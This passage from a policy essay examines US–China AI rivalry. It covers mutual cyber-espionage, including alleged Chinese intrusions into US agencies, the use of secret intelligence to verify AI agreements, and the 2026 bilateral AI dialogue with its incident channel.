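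China might even benefit from some American spying that it never discovers. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh found in 2025 that neither Chinese officials' public statements nor the available evidence on investment showed China racing towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches the best humans at every kind of mental work. If China was not racing then and still is not, an American spy in the right network would find evidence of that, and Washington would have less reason to race or to sabotage Chinese projects.

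### Chinese hackers in American networks

The United States is exposed too. On 26 August 2026, the Justice Department said it had seized internet domains belonging to two hacking platforms, QScan and QTRouter. Outlook India, relaying a Reuters report, says the department identified their operator as Nanjing Xinjiuwei Network Technology, whose clients allegedly included the MSS and the PLA. The report mentions an affidavit (a sworn statement) but no criminal charges.

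The affidavit says the hackers had been active since at least 2018. In September 2024 they allegedly broke into three Energy Department laboratories, the National Institutes of Health and a US maker of security devices. Other attempts failed, including one on NASA in 2019 and one on the Senate in March 2026. The laboratory breaches are the most relevant to AI because some of the department's laboratories run supercomputers for nuclear weapons research, but the affidavit doesn't name the three.

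The Chinese embassy said it wasn't familiar with the details and that China opposes all cyberattacks. The next day Beijing warned the United States against "smearing" it, according to CNA's *China rejects US hacking claims* (2026). An affidavit is stronger evidence than an anonymous briefing because the person who swears it can be prosecuted for lying. But no court has tested this affidavit at trial, and outsiders can't see all the evidence behind it.

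The December reports of breaches at US agencies rest on weaker public evidence. IANS's *China-linked hackers likely breached CIA, FBI systems with AI tool* cites a *New York Times* report that officials were "more confident" that hackers linked to China were responsible. The breached systems included the FBI's National Crime Information Center, a database that police across the country use, and a system that the CIA and other agencies use to analyse public information. By the evening of 4 December, none of the agencies had publicly said who was responsible.

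ARTEX, the tool the hackers probably used, was too widespread by then for its use to identify them. According to Gulf News, researchers had found more than 1,600 of its control panels exposed on the internet by early November. However, Hindustan Times reports that officials and experts thought it unusual for so many breaches to succeed in different places at once. It isn't clear whether the hackers took anything sensitive.

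These reports show that well-funded American agencies can't reliably keep intruders out, so Washington can't assume it would be safe from retaliation. They don't show that China has access to the systems on which American companies train their models. If each country has broken into the other's government networks, both are exposed, as MAIM requires. But one may be more exposed than the other, and each may believe it has the better access.

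### Secret intelligence as a check on an agreement

Countries have long used intelligence to check whether others are keeping their promises. The 1972 missile defence treaty relied on "national technical means", mostly satellites, and both sides promised not to interfere with them. Barnett and Scher suggest that states could monitor AI in a similar way, by combining their own intelligence with agreed inspections.

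Both governments would find hacking much harder to accept than satellite surveillance. A satellite photographs a data centre from space and can't damage it, while an implant that reads training records may also be able to alter them. A promise not to interfere with the other side's implants would require China to leave American malware in its laboratories. China is unlikely to agree to that, and the United States would not accept Chinese malware in its own laboratories.

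Secret access could still help even if the agreement never mentioned it. If China declared 20 large clusters and the NSA saw evidence of a twenty-first, American negotiators could ask to inspect that site. If the NSA found nothing suspicious, the president might be more willing to sign. Knowing that the other side may be watching could also discourage both governments from cheating, even if they never discussed it.

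Proving a violation can expose the source of the evidence. A stolen document may reveal which computer it came from, and perhaps which employee had access to it. A government that publishes its evidence may lose the source, but if it keeps the evidence secret, other countries may not believe it. Political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson call this the disclosure dilemma in *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020).

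That happened with a treaty that banned certain land-based missiles. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, but it did not publicly name the missile until late 2017. Russia denied the accusation and complained about the lack of evidence. NATO as a whole did not declare Russia in violation until December 2018, and the treaty ended the following August.

One solution is to give secret evidence to an organisation that can investigate for itself. In February 1993 the United States showed the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency satellite photographs of sites that North Korea appeared to have concealed. The photographs supported the agency's request to inspect the sites, but North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. No comparable agency exists for AI, and China would probably distrust evidence that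 only the NSA could have collected.

Intelligence can also check some promises more easily than others. An intruder in a data centre might be able to confirm that a training run stayed within an agreed limit on chips. A promise to keep humans in charge of military AI would be much harder to check, because it depends on how commanders use their systems in a crisis. Spying on those systems would require access to military command networks, where it would be most dangerous for an implant to be discovered.

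### The US–China AI dialogue

The two governments have begun to talk about AI, but they haven't announced any agreement that would need this kind of checking. They held a first round in September 2026 as part of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). That round was the first under the trade mechanism, but American and Chinese officials had already discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024.

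At the end of Xi Jinping's state visit that month, both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it.

Neither statement defines an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor who commented to the news agency AFP, asked whether the term would cover a stolen model or an AI-assisted intrusion, and who would be at each end of the line. In the imaginary crisis in Inner Mongolia, the channel wouldn't cover an implant if "incident" means only an accident with a country's own AI. If the term includes hacking, each government would have to discuss operations that it normally refuses to confirm or deny.

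US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the dialogue for the United States, said on 10 November that it should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026) reports that he also expected the two sides to share ways of testing advanced models before release. Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier in charge of trade, may be able to negotiate such exchanges, but they are less obvious contacts for discussing an implant because neither runs an intelligence service or a military.

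Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions". The Chinese account was less specific, quoting Xi as saying that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Bessent's version would considerably extend the November 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

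The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of what they would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution had said before the summit that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

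The two governments had scheduled the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. It is unclear whether that meeting took place or whether the incident channel is working yet. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Military officials have separate channels. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that a working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. These officials may be better placed than trade negotiators to handle a suspected attack on a data centre, but only if both sides are willing to talk. In February 2023, after a US fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and China declined.
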